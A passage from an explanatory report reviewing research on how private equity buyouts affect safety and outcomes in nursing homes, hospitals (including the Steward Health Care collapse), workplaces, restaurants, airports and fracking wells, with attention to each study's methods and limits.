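One of the largest deals in the study shows how rent can replace debt. The private equity firm Carlyle bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and the chain began renting them back. A *Washington Post* investigation found that care deteriorated after the sale. In 2018 HCR ManorCare, unable to pay its interest and rent, entered bankruptcy proceedings, and Carlyle sold its stake to the landlord. Carlyle had recovered most of its money long before the company failed, though a single case can't establish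 that the rent caused the decline in care.

Several figures from the 2021 draft changed in the revision, and some disappeared. The revision also dropped nonprofit homes from the comparison.

| | 2021 draft | August 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 7.4 million | 4.2 million |
| Rise in mortality | 1.7 points (10%) | 2.0 points (11%) |
| Implied deaths | 20,150 | about 22,500 |
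| Amount billed per stay | +19.5% | +8% |
| Starting antipsychotics | +50% | no estimate |
| Frontline nursing hours | −3% | −2.8% |
| Registered nurses' hours | +8% | +10% |
| Management fees | +7.7% | +5.7% |
| Building rent | +75% | +77% |
| Interest | +325% | +224% |
| Cash on hand | −38% | no estimate |

The published article's abstract repeats the 11% figure and the shift toward lower-risk patients, but doesn't give a number of deaths. It calls the effects of private equity "nuanced", with harm to a subset of patients.

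### Could something else explain the deaths?

Funds favored large urban homes that belonged to chains and had lower ratings, and they might also have picked homes that were about to get worse. Gupta and colleagues tested this by repeating their analysis as if the buyouts had happened a few years earlier. The estimated rise in mortality was only 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the acquired homes don't seem to have been in decline already, though the test can't rule out a change that happened to start at the time of the deal. The study also can't show what a buyout would do to a home that no fund wanted.

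The distance estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.9 points without the adjustments for patients' health, though these should make little difference if people near private equity homes are no sicker than others. It rises to 4.0 when the researchers compare patients within smaller local areas. All their main checks gave increases in mortality, from 1.8 to 4.3 points, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Among patients who lived so far from any private equity home that a few extra miles would hardly affect their choice, distance did not predict death, as it might have if private equity homes simply stood in unhealthy places.

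Chain ownership does not appear to explain the effect. A large company may standardize care or cut local staff whoever owns it, but the estimate stayed the same when Gupta and colleagues controlled for whether a home belonged to a chain. They also analyzed only the five biggest deals, in which funds bought chains that were already large and hardly changed in size afterward. The effect in those deals was about 4 points, twice the main estimate.

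### Long-stay residents

*Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) covers residents who had lived in the same home for at least 100 days, a group the mortality estimate leaves out. It follows 9,632 residents of 302 homes that private equity firms bought between 2013 and 2017, and about 250,000 residents of other for-profit homes. Its main measures are emergency visits and hospital stays for conditions that good care can largely prevent. Both come from Medicare's payment records, so a home can't improve them by reporting selectively.

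After a buyout, the share of residents with a preventable emergency visit in a given quarter rose by 1.7 percentage points, or 11.1%, relative to other homes. By the same comparison, the share with a preventable hospital stay rose by 1.0 point, or 8.7%, and Medicare's costs rose by about $270 per resident per quarter. Braun and colleagues used difference-in-differences without an instrument. They adjusted for 66 medical conditions, but part of these increases could still have come from a shift toward sicker residents that the records missed.

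Earlier studies of nursing home buyouts were less consistent. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five chains in Ohio that also used distance to deal with patient selection. It found little evidence of worse care for long-stay residents, but it did not examine deaths. Other research found that private equity homes in the largest chains had more staffing deficiencies than other homes, but that the number did not change after the buyout. In Florida, private equity homes had higher margins and fewer staff.

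According to Gupta and colleagues, two early studies found that American private equity homes did as well as others or better during the Covid-19 pandemic, when thin staffing and a lack of cash might have been expected to cause problems. One was Braun, Yun and colleagues (2020), *Comparative Performance of Private Equity–Owned US Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. These results count against the idea that private equity homes are worse in every respect. But Gupta and colleagues chose not to study the pandemic, partly because funds may have owned homes in places where the virus spread differently.

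### Does competition protect patients?

Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, found that the effect of a buyout on staffing depends on how many rivals a home has nearby. In highly competitive areas, private equity owners raised spending on nursing staff by $2.08 per patient per day, enough to pay for 16% more time from registered nurses. In less competitive areas, they also hired registered nurses but covered the whole cost by cutting other nursing staff. The pattern held among homes bought by the same fund in the same deal, so differences between funds probably don't explain it.

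They also studied what happened when Medicare introduced its star ratings in December 2008. Detailed figures on each home had been online for years with little effect on where people went, but the stars were easy to understand. Private equity homes responded more strongly than comparable homes, increasing registered nurses' hours by an additional 17% and cutting those of licensed practical nurses by 5%. They did this partly because the scoring rules counted registered nurses' hours twice and gave no extra credit for a licensed practical nurse over a cheaper nursing assistant. But the homes also spent about $45,000 a year more on staff than they would have if they had responded like other homes, and they improved more on inspections.

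Owners who respond this strongly to ratings might provide good care where families can see its quality and choose another home. That fits the theory that hidden quality is the easiest to cut. The mortality evidence doesn't clearly follow this pattern. In their 2021 draft, Gupta and colleagues found no clear difference in the effect on deaths between areas with more and less competition. In the 2023 revision, the estimated effect was larger in urban counties (2.6 points) than in rural ones (1.4), although families in cities usually have more homes to choose from.

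## What happened in hospitals after buyouts?

In *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry*, Gao, Sevilir and Kim (2023) found no rise in deaths after buyouts in the hospitals they studied. They suggest that buyouts might do less harm in hospitals than in nursing homes partly because hospital patients are younger and more mobile, so an owner who cuts care too far may lose them. But people who arrive by ambulance have little choice of hospital, and the most direct evidence of extra deaths comes from emergency departments.

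### Emergency departments and intensive care

In *Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition* (2025), Sneha Kannan and four other researchers used Medicare records from 2009 to 2019 to compare 49 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 293 similar hospitals that they had not. Miller reports in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* that, relative to the other hospitals, the acquired ones cut salary spending by 18% in emergency departments and 16% in intensive care, and cut full-time staff by 11.6%. Deaths in their emergency departments rose by 7 per 10,000 visits, or 13% of the earlier rate of 52.

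2 Minute Medicine's *Staffing and clinical impacts of private equity acquisition of hospitals* reports the dollar figures as averages per inpatient bed day, so the 18% does not mean that employees took an 18% pay cut.

| Salary spending per bed day | Acquired hospitals, before and after | Other hospitals, before and after | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | $69.37 → $65.96 | $81.59 → $89.03 | −$12.63 |
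| Intensive care | $53.25 → $48.90 | $57.53 → $60.39 | −$8.46 |
| Whole hospital | $1,057 → $994 | $1,249 → $1,344 | −$176 |

Salary spending in the acquired hospitals' emergency departments fell by only about 5%. The gap between them and other hospitals grew mostly because the other hospitals raised their spending. In intensive care, cuts at the acquired hospitals account for more than half of the gap's growth. The acquired hospitals already spent less than the others before the buyouts.

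Emergency deaths fell at the other hospitals, so the rate at the acquired ones did not simply rise from 52 to 59 per 10,000 visits. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 12.3 extra deaths per 10,000 visits, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not. The acquired hospitals had about a million emergency visits in the data. If half of those came after the buyouts, the estimate implies roughly 350 extra deaths.

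Before the buyouts, the hospitals were in no worse financial or clinical condition than the comparison hospitals, according to Medical Economics' *Study: Less staff, greater mortality in private equity hospital emergency departments*. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports that the emergency patients' recorded characteristics didn't clearly change. But the researchers did not compare private equity with other kinds of buyer, so some of the effect could come from the disruption that any takeover causes.

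### When patients die somewhere else

Deaths among intensive care patients did not change, either in the hospital or within 7 or 30 days. This seems odd at first, because salary spending fell by almost as large a percentage in intensive care as in the emergency department.

The researchers suggest that hospitals that cut intensive care salaries may have fewer staffed intensive care beds, which leaves critically ill patients waiting in the emergency department. Any who die while waiting are counted as emergency deaths, not intensive care deaths. This would explain the pattern, but the researchers inferred it from salaries and deaths and did not observe patients waiting.

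Transfers also make the death figures harder to interpret, because a patient who dies after being transferred does not count as a death at the first hospital. After the buyouts, the share of patients transferred to another hospital rose by 0.47 percentage points in intensive care and by 0.1 points in emergency departments. The emergency department increase equals 10 per 10,000 visits, compared with an increase in deaths there of 7 per 10,000. If three of those ten additional patients would have died in the emergency department had they stayed, deaths there would have risen by 10 per 10,000 instead.

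Emergency deaths rose at acquired hospitals even though the hospitals transferred more patients elsewhere, which should have made their own death counts look better. A transfer can also help the patient if the second hospital has staff and equipment that the first one lacks. Intensive care stays became shorter too, and the researchers take the shorter stays and the additional transfers as signs that the hospitals had become less able to care for very sick people.

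### Falls and infections

An earlier study, *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023), examined harm that patients suffer during a hospital stay, such as falls, certain infections and severe pressure ulcers. Medicare calls these hospital-acquired conditions, considers them preventable, and pays less to hospitals that have many of them. They measure safety more directly than deaths do, because they don't include the deaths of patients who were already dying on arrival.

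The study compared about 662,000 stays at 51 acquired hospitals with 4.2 million stays at 259 others, from three years before each buyout to three years after. It matched the hospitals on region, size, teaching status and type of ownership, then compared the change at the acquired hospitals with the change at the others (difference-in-differences).

Hospital-acquired conditions rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays relative to the other hospitals (confidence interval 2.0 to 7.2). This is a 25.4% increase, or about one more patient harmed per 2,200 stays. Falls rose by 1.9 per 10,000 (27.3%). Infections from central lines, which are tubes inserted into a large vein, rose by 1.5 per 10,000 (37.7%), even though the acquired hospitals inserted 16% fewer of these lines. These two changes imply about 64% more infections per line.

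The rate of infection after surgery doubled at the acquired hospitals, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 relevant operations, and fell at the others. But there were far fewer operations than hospital stays, and the adjusted estimate is compatible with no effect.

These counts come from billing records, so more thorough record-keeping could raise them without any change in care. But hospitals have little financial reason to record these events, since doing so brings no extra payment and can lead to a penalty.

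Deaths in the hospital, by contrast, fell from 3.5% to 3.2% of stays at acquired hospitals and from 3.5% to 3.3% at the others, an adjusted difference of 0.2 percentage points in favor of the acquired hospitals. By 30 days after discharge, the difference in deaths, wherever they occurred, had shrunk to 0.1 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

Kannan and colleagues suspect that the acquired hospitals admitted healthier patients and transferred more of the sickest to other hospitals. After the buyouts, the patients they admitted were slightly younger and less likely to be poor. Transfers to other acute care hospitals rose by 12.2%, and by 36.2% among patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

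Transfers probably can't explain the whole fall in hospital deaths. Transfers rose by about 30 per 10,000 stays, while deaths in the hospital fell by about 17. To explain the whole fall, more than half of the additional transferred patients would have had to die in the first hospital if they had stayed there. A shift toward healthier patients could explain the rest, though the average age changed by only a tenth of a year. Care may also have improved for some patients.

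The researchers also argue that the acquired hospitals could have gotten relatively worse, because deaths within 7 and 30 days had been on a better trend there before the buyouts, yet the hospitals showed no advantage afterward. But this difference in earlier trends also makes the 30-day result less reliable.

### Which jobs were cut

Gao, Sevilir and Kim studied a larger group of hospitals over a longer period. They identified 419 hospitals bought between 2001 and 2018 by private equity firms or by hospital companies those firms owned. They matched acquired hospitals with similar ones that no one had bought, then followed both groups for up to eight years after the deal.

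Total employment fell by about 6% and stayed there. The number of core workers (nurses, doctors and pharmacists) fell by about 16% over roughly the first four years, then recovered almost completely. Administrative staff fell by 17% at first and by more than 20% in the later years. At hospitals that had been nonprofit, the later fall was 33%. Gao and colleagues conclude that private equity firms mainly cut excess overhead, the kind of waste Jensen expected debt to eliminate.

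This study found no significant increase after buyouts in deaths within 30 days of admission for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. It used Medicare's published death rates, adjusted for how sick each hospital's patients were. Readmissions within 30 days did not rise either. The mix of illnesses stayed about as costly to treat as before, and privately insured patients were no younger or richer, so a change in which patients the hospitals treated is a less obvious explanation here than in the study of falls and infections.

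The loss of core workers was temporary, but it lasted for most of a typical private equity holding period. Hiring nurses later did not help patients admitted in the meantime, and some hospitals may have had a new owner by the time they rehired.

Patients became less satisfied and remained so in the later years. They gave lower scores for how well nurses and doctors communicated, whether help came when they needed it, and the hospital overall. Gao and colleagues suggest that losing administrative staff disrupted services such as scheduling and meals. That could explain the lower overall score, but a slow response to a call for help sounds more like a shortage of nurses. The Washington Examiner's *Private equity drains resources from U.S. hospitals* cites another study, from 2025, in which overall ratings fell by 2.4 percentage points relative to similar hospitals, and by 5.2 points by the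 third year.

Hospitals bought by other for-profit owners look no better in this comparison. They lost 29% of their core workers in the first years and did not regain them, while the number of administrative staff didn't fall. Patient satisfaction also declined. This suggests that some effects of a hospital buyout would follow a takeover by any profit-seeking owner.

To test whether buyouts caused the job cuts, Gao and colleagues used changes in state laws that restrict companies from employing doctors. When a state relaxed its rules, private equity firms bought more hospitals there, and administrative staff fell by over 9% while core staff didn't change. However, the increase in buyouts was small and could hardly explain a 9% fall across all the hospitals in the comparison, so the new rules may have affected staffing in other ways. The economists didn't apply this test to deaths, so their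 evidence on patients comes only from the matched comparison.

*Private equity in the hospital industry*, the version they later published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, reaches the same conclusion about efficiency and patient outcomes. It also finds larger changes when the buyer specialized in health care, as Gupta and colleagues had found for nursing homes.

In *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (2022), Cerullo, Yang and colleagues found a clear improvement for heart attack patients after buyouts. They used records of more than 21 million Medicare patients with one of five serious conditions. The death rate among heart attack patients was 1.1 percentage points lower in the hospital and 1.4 points lower within 30 days, while the other four conditions showed no significant differences. Because the heart attack result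 did not fade after patients left the hospital, it is harder to dismiss than the fall in hospital deaths that Kannan, Bruch and Song found, which they think healthier patients may explain.

### Why the answers differ

| Deaths counted | Researchers | Change after buyout |
|---|---|---|
| In the emergency department | Kannan and others, 2025 | Up 7 per 10,000 visits |
| Intensive care patients, up to 30 days | Kannan and others, 2025 | No clear change |
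| All Medicare inpatients, in the hospital | Kannan and colleagues, 2023 | Down 0.2 points |
| All Medicare inpatients, up to 30 days after discharge | Kannan and colleagues, 2023 | No clear change |
| Heart attack patients, up to 30 days | Cerullo and colleagues | Down 1.4 points |
| Heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia patients, up to 30 days | Gao and colleagues | No clear change |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because most of the table covers only inpatients and so leaves out people who die in the emergency department before admission. More patients could therefore die in a hospital's emergency department while its published death rate for heart failure stays the same.

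Death rates could also stay flat despite extra falls and infections. If one in ten of the 4.6 additional conditions per 10,000 stays were fatal, that would add about half a death per 10,000, too few to detect against a normal rate of around 350. Gao and colleagues checked three illnesses, but not sepsis, which had the largest increase in transfers.

The studies' different time frames also matter. Both studies led by Kannan end three years after the buyout, when Gao and colleagues found that core staffing was still low. Gao and colleagues' death rates cover three-year periods ending as late as the sixth year after the buyout, so some include the recovery in staffing.

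The early staff cuts are better established than any effect on deaths. The increases in hospital-acquired conditions and emergency deaths both deserve weight, but each finding comes from about 50 hospitals, and the research teams overlap. Neither rests on an instrumental variable like the one Gupta and colleagues used for nursing homes, where the evidence on mortality is stronger.

### Steward Health Care

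The best-known hospital buyout, that of Steward Health Care, ended in bankruptcy. *The Steward Health Care Report*, from the office of Massachusetts Senator Edward Markey, collects court filings, inspection results and press reports on the buyout. Markey used it to argue for a bill to regulate private equity in health care, so the report's selection of facts favors his argument.

In November 2010 the private equity firm Cerberus bought six nonprofit hospitals in Massachusetts and formed Steward Health Care. The state's attorney general approved the deal on conditions that included spending $400 million on capital projects, keeping the hospitals open and accepting five years of state monitoring. Steward closed one Massachusetts hospital in 2014, which Senator Ed Markey's office says breached its agreements with the state.

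The monitoring ended in 2015. Less than a year later, Steward began selling its hospitals' land and buildings to Medical Properties Trust, a company that owns and rents out hospital property. The money helped pay down debt and repay Cerberus, according to Harvard Magazine's *Private Equity in Medicine and the Quality of Care* (2024). It also paid for an expansion to more than 30 hospitals across the country. Markey's office, citing the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, puts Cerberus's total profit at $800 million.

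The hospitals now owed rent, and under such leases the tenant usually also pays for repairs, utilities and taxes. By early 2019, Bloomberg was reporting unpaid bills for linen, food, utilities and boiler repairs. That year, federal inspectors cited Steward's hospital in Houston for putting suicidal patients in rooms where they could hang themselves.

Unpaid bills then began to affect treatment. A patient ombudsman, who independently monitored care in the bankruptcy case, reported that a Florida hospital lost its on-call surgeons in 2022 because Steward was late in paying them. Suppliers repossessed medical devices, and a 39-year-old woman who had recently given birth bled to death after one of the devices was taken.

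Steward filed for bankruptcy on May 6, 2024, and put all 31 of its hospitals up for sale. The ombudsmen found long-vacant jobs, broken equipment, missing supplies and canceled procedures. Two more Massachusetts hospitals closed that August. One had the only emergency department within 30 minutes, and its ombudsman warned that neighboring hospitals did not have the staff to take its patients. In all, Steward closed eight hospitals between 2014 and 2024.

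Cerberus disputes this account of its role and says its long-term investment kept the hospitals running. CBS News reports that Steward's chief executive, Ralph de la Torre, did not appear before a Senate committee despite a subpoena, and that the committee voted to hold him in contempt. Axios' *Senate report slams private equity's hospital ownership* (2025) reports that a bipartisan Senate Budget Committee investigation of two other hospital chains found that owners had put financial interests ahead of patients.

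Steward's history shows how financial decisions can affect patients. A company that sells its buildings must then pay rent, and if it runs short of cash and stops paying suppliers, a device may be missing when a doctor needs it. A single case can trace these steps in a way that comparisons of averages can't, but it can't show how often this happens or how the six original hospitals would have fared under another owner. Markey's office reports that heart failure patients at two Steward hospitals were 40% more likely to die in 2024 than in 2017, while survival improved nationally. Those were two of more than 30 hospitals, and the report has no matched comparison group.

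The larger studies also followed hospitals too briefly to record a collapse like Steward's. Steward sold its property about six years after the buyout and went bankrupt after more than thirteen, while Kannan's teams followed hospitals for three years and Gao and colleagues for eight. Gao and colleagues found that only four private equity hospitals in their matched sample closed within eight years, compared with nine in the control group. That is good evidence against the idea that funds buy hospitals to shut them quickly, but it doesn't tell us much about slower failures.

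Steward's arrangement with its landlord is fairly common among hospitals owned by private equity. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Private Equity Hospital Tracker* (2026) lists 447 such hospitals in the US and finds that property trusts own the real estate of at least 30% of them, compared with at least 12% of all for-profit hospitals.

### Where evidence is missing

Less is known about doctors' practices. For *Health Care Consolidation* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates public spending for Congress, reviewed research published between January 2021 and July 2025. It found no rigorous studies of how private equity investment in physician practices affects the quality of care or patients' access to it. About 6.5% of American physicians worked in practices with private equity investment in 2024.

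*Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* covers 2016 to 2022 and finds no significant change in preventable hospital admissions after private equity firms bought primary care practices. Emergency visits fell by 1.4%. These results are reassuring only about the short term, because some harms in primary care, such as a missed cancer, take longer to appear.

The poor ownership records that hampered MedPAC's staff also affect hospital research. Medicare collects ownership data mainly to prevent fraud and improper payments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hospital Ownership* (2024), so researchers piece together lists of buyouts from press releases, financial filings and commercial databases.

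Psychiatric hospitals may be the most important omission from these studies. They make up about a third of the hospitals on the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's list, but Gao and colleagues studied only general hospitals and Kannan's teams studied acute care. Some psychiatric patients cannot legally leave, and others may struggle to convince anyone that their care is poor.

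## Where did buyouts leave safety intact or improve it?

Outside health care, several studies have found that safety held steady or improved after buyouts. The broadest, *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020), found that workplace injury rates fell by 11% to 15% after private equity firms bought publicly traded companies.

### Injuries at work

Cohn and colleagues studied buyouts from 1997 to 2007 using a yearly government survey of American workplaces, which must log every injury that needs more than first aid. They matched each acquired workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same narrow industry that had not been through a buyout. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how injuries changed in the two groups over the four years before and after each deal.

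The survey covers only a sample of workplaces each year, so few appeared both before and after a buyout. The researchers linked more than 13,000 workplaces to the acquired companies but could use only 395 of them, at 114 companies.

Before the buyouts, these workplaces had 6.7 injuries a year per 100 employees, close to the rate in the comparison group. The rate then fell by 0.74 to 1.00 relative to that group, depending on the adjustments. The average acquired workplace had 448 employees, so it had three or four fewer injuries a year. Injuries serious enough to cause time off or a change of duties fell by 7% to 13%. Nothing changed in the first year. The fall began in the second year and lasted through the fourth, which makes sense if new owners need time to change how people work.

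Inspectors also found violations less often after the buyouts. Before the buyouts, 60% of surprise inspections by OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, found a violation, and 33% found a serious one. Compared with similar workplaces, the chance of any violation then fell by 9% to 12%, and the chance of a serious one fell by 22% to 29%.

Companies whose injury rates fell more were also more likely to list on a stock exchange later, which is usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell a company. The link is statistically weak, and good management could explain both the safety record and the listing. But it doesn't suggest that owners lost money by making work safer.

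Executives interviewed for the study said companies tracked their operations much more closely after a buyout, including downtime, production errors and sometimes injuries. In the University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*, Malcolm Wardlaw says new owners often caught up on maintenance that the company had put off.

In a December 2018 draft, however, Cohn and colleagues found no change in injury rates after buyouts of companies that were already private. In the final version, they report the same result but caution that this group, 108 workplaces at 78 companies, may be too small to reveal a change. The difference between buyouts of public and private companies is at least marginally significant in every version of the test. The result for private companies matters because their buyouts outnumbered those of public companies by almost two to one in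 the researchers' starting list.

One explanation is that a buyout frees a listed company from the pressure to report good earnings every quarter, which Stein modeled. Injuries fell more at companies that many stock analysts had followed, whose shareholders traded often, or that showed signs of having flattered their earnings. A former executive at one private equity firm said the firm sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years, an option listed companies don't have. If this explanation is right, these buyouts lengthened the horizon of the people running the companies. Cohn and colleagues call it speculative because the companies differed in many other ways.

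Debt may have limited the reduction in injuries. Serious injuries fell less where the buyout added more debt, but this result is only marginally significant, the pattern for all injuries is unclear, and the study had data on debt after the buyout for only some companies.

The study also covers everyday hazards much better than disasters. In 2014, sprains, strains and tears made up 37% of American workplace injuries that led to lost workdays, while fires and explosions caused 0.1%. Counts of sprains and falls do little to predict an accident like the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. Before the explosion, managers twice removed a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets. BP was a listed company, so this kind of cost pressure can arise without a buyout.

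### Could the harm have moved elsewhere?

Cohn and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that fear of reporting explains the fall in recorded injuries. First, violations also fell, and inspectors record those themselves. Second, workers should be most afraid to report injuries where jobs are being cut, but recorded injuries fell less at workplaces that cut staff. Some underreporting is still possible, since workers could report a smaller share of their injuries even as a workplace becomes safer.

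Injuries might also have fallen because companies automated their most dangerous jobs or outsourced them. Employment at the acquired workplaces fell by about 13%, but the cuts were deeper where injuries had been rare, which suggests that companies cut office jobs first. One retailer, Garden Ridge Pottery, cut its administrative staff from 350 to 60. Injuries also fell no more in industries with many routine tasks, which are the easiest to automate or send abroad, than in other industries. But the researchers had no data on individual jobs, so they couldn't tell whether a company had contracted out dangerous work.

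Packers Sanitation Services is that kind of contractor. Its employees clean the machinery in slaughterhouses and other food plants, often overnight. According to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Profit Over Safety* (2022), the Government Accountability Office found in 2016 that OSHA did not require plants to report contractors' injuries. A plant can therefore report fewer injuries by outsourcing its cleaning, without making the work any safer.

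Packers went through four private equity buyouts between 2007 and 2018. In December 2017, it borrowed to pay its third set of owners $340 million, five months before they sold it to Blackstone. It paid Blackstone $432 million in 2019 and 2020. In the three years after Blackstone bought the company, OSHA investigated at least four amputations and three deaths among its employees. In one case, an unguarded rotating blade decapitated a worker who was rinsing a poultry chiller. OSHA issued 38 citations to Packers over about five years, 20 of them for machines that nobody had locked off before cleaning.

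In 2021 a nitrogen leak at a Georgia poultry plant killed six people who worked for a company other than Packers. OSHA cited Packers for 19 violations at the plant, including failures to train its employees about chemical hazards. The agency proposed fines of $286,720, about a thousandth of the dividend Packers had paid Blackstone in November 2020. Packers contested the fines.

Much of this account comes from a campaign group, and some of the injury figures come from another advocacy organization, the National Employment Law Project. It put Packers' amputation rate at five times that of manufacturing workers, but cleaning slaughterhouse machines would be dangerous under any owner. The report doesn't compare Packers with rival cleaning companies or give its injury record before 2007, so it can't show that buyouts or debt made the work more dangerous. Even so, the company paid hundreds of millions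 of dollars in dividends while inspectors repeatedly found machines that weren't locked off when they should have been.

Injury records also miss people who lose their jobs. Garcia-Gomez, Maug and Obernberger (2022), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health*, followed 55,752 employees of 274 Dutch buyout companies, including those who left. They matched these employees with similar people at other companies, taking earlier health into account, and tracked both groups until the fourth year after the buyout. The outcomes included total health spending and prescriptions for antidepressants and for heart and digestive problems.

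The study found no measurable effect on health. The two groups' results were nearly identical, so the finding doesn't merely reflect a lack of data. But by the fourth year the buyout employees earned about €1,300 a year less, and those who had been taking heart medication lost a further €2,500. Welfare payments replaced about half of the average loss, and Dutch health insurance does not depend on having a job. Americans who lose their jobs after a buyout have less protection, so their health might suffer more.

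### Restaurants and airports

The restaurant evidence comes closest to an experiment. *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein and Sheen, 2014) uses surprise health inspections in Florida from 2002 to 2012. In that period, private equity firms bought 94 chains with about 3,700 restaurants in the state. Critical violations, such as storing food at an unsafe temperature, fell by about 0.66 per inspection, or 15%, after a buyout. Less dangerous violations, such as poor lighting, did not change. Bernstein (2016), summarizing the paper's final version, reports that total violations were down 25% by the fourth year.

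Funds might have bought chains that were about to improve anyway. To test this, Bernstein and Sheen used the fact that many chains run some restaurants themselves and license others to independent owners, called franchisees. The two kinds look the same to customers, and any trend affecting the brand should reach both. But a chain's new owner has much less control over the franchisees. Burger King's franchisees, for example, sued the company partly over an order to sell a double cheeseburger for $1.

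After the buyouts, critical violations per inspection fell by 0.32 more at company-run restaurants than at franchised ones, where the fall of 0.22 was not statistically significant. Franchised restaurants with a company-run one nearby improved later, perhaps because they had to compete with it. This is good evidence that the new owners caused the improvement, though another kind of buyer might have achieved the same.

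The number of employees per restaurant fell by 2.8%, so someone who looked only at staffing would probably have concluded that safety got worse. Menu prices did not rise and may have fallen slightly. Training and supervision seem to have mattered more than the number of employees, since much of the improvement was in how employees handled food.

*All Clear for Takeoff* (Howell, Jang and colleagues, 2024) deals with selection in another way, by studying 30 auctions of government-owned airports in which a private equity fund and another private bidder both reached the final round. Passengers per flight rose by 13% and the rate of canceled flights fell by almost half where the fund won, with little or no improvement where the other bidder did. The funds enlarged terminals and increased revenue instead of cutting costs.

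These are measures of efficiency and service, not accidents. A lower cancellation rate could even be a bad sign if some of the flights that left should have been cancelled. The study is better evidence that a fund with a limited life will pay for large, visible investments, which Stein's model predicts owners will cut last.

In a 2022 draft, Howell and colleagues found the largest gains where a rival airport was nearby and where the owner had a longer lease. Both findings fit the theory, but subgroup results like these can be fragile. The draft also found larger gains where governments were less corrupt, while the published abstract of *All Clear for Takeoff* says that funds are especially effective in more corrupt countries.

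### When pollution gets cheaper

*Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* (Bellon, 2022) compares private equity ownership under strict and lax enforcement within one industry. It covers the chemicals companies used to frack 166,279 American oil and gas wells between 2010 and 2021. In states with above-median enforcement, private equity ownership reduced the relative use of toxic chemicals by 25%. The reduction was 52% in states where most voters supported the Democratic Party, which tends to regulate pollution more strictly. There was no reduction when private equity firms financed wells without controlling the company, so the effect seems to come more from control than from money.

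States differ in many ways besides enforcement, so Bellon also used a change in the law. In 2015 the federal government issued a rule that would have restricted fracking on federal and Native American land. A court blocked it in 2016, the Trump administration withdrew it in 2017, and a lawsuit in 2018 made regulation more likely again. While the threat of regulation was low, companies owned by private equity increased their use of toxic chemicals on the affected land by 40% relative to their wells elsewhere.

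Bellon concludes that private equity owners pursue profit harder than other owners, so they reduce harm when causing it is expensive and cause more when it is cheap. The exact percentages are less certain because an early draft by Bellon reported a 70% overall reduction in toxic pollution. The published version of *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* limits the finding to companies that were private before the buyout, so relief from stock-market pressure can't explain the cleaner wells, although it might explain the fall in injuries.

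### Comparing the industries

Bellon argues that liability can explain why the results were good in restaurants and workplaces but bad in nursing homes. A poisoned diner or an injured worker has a clear claim against the company. This is slightly too simple, because diners often can't tell which meal made them ill, and American employees generally have to claim on their employer's insurance instead of suing. But injuries can raise the employer's premiums, so the employer still pays for some of the harm.

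Liability decides who pays for the harm, which is one of the four conditions that matter in theory. The table gives rough judgments of how the industries compare on all four.

| Setting | Who sees the hazard | Who pays for the harm | How soon it appears | Can customers leave? | After buyouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Inspectors, staff | Diners, and the restaurant through fines and lost business | Hours or days | Easily | Fewer violations |
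| Other workplaces | Workers, inspectors | Workers, and the employer through premiums and lost work | Usually at once | Often, but workers bear the risk | Fewer injuries if the company was listed |
| Airports | Airlines, regulators | Airlines and passengers, and the airport through lost traffic | Poor service at once, accidents rarely | Sometimes | Better service, accidents not studied |
| Oil and gas wells | The company, regulators if they look | The company under strict enforcement, otherwise neighbors | Sometimes after years | Neighbors usually can't | Less or more pollution, depending on enforcement |
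| Nursing homes | Staff, families in part | Mostly residents | Days to months | Rarely | More deaths among short-stay patients |
| Emergency departments | Staff | Mostly patients | Hours or days | Rarely | More deaths |

The pattern fits restaurants and nursing homes, the two extremes, fairly well. The fracking study supports it more strongly than any comparison between industries does, because the expected cost of harm varies within the study while the type of owner stays the same.

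The example of emergency departments suggests that how quickly harm occurs matters less than whether anyone can trace it to its cause. A patient may die within hours of a staffing failure, but some emergency patients would have died anyway, and the family may never learn that the department was short a nurse.

Other results don't fit this explanation well. Gao and colleagues found no increase in deaths among hospital inpatients, and Cerullo and colleagues found fewer deaths among heart attack patients, who can't shop around for a hospital. In the Dutch study, employees' health did not decline, even though work stress was hard to see and slow to do damage, and the public health system would have paid for much of that damage. At Packers, an unguarded blade was easy to see and the harm was immediate. That case fits only if a hazard's visibility matters little when fines are small and workers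 are less likely to challenge their employer. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project describes Packers' workers this way, saying they are often immigrants or people with criminal records.

The four conditions also can't explain why injuries fell after buyouts of listed companies but not after buyouts of private ones, because both kinds of company faced the same inspectors and similar insurance rules.

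Part of the contrast between industries may arise because researchers measured violations in restaurants but deaths in nursing homes. Nursing homes' inspection ratings barely fell, so a study using only inspection data would have found little wrong there. Economists also proposed explanations like Bellon's after seeing many of these results, and four conditions can be made to fit almost any pattern across so few industries.

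Even where the conditions apply, they explain only why an owner would leave safety intact. For safety to improve, the previous managers must have neglected something, and the new owner must know how to fix it. Restaurants' inspection results improved most when the fund's partners had experience running businesses, particularly restaurants.

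## Is the cause the debt, the short horizon or something else?

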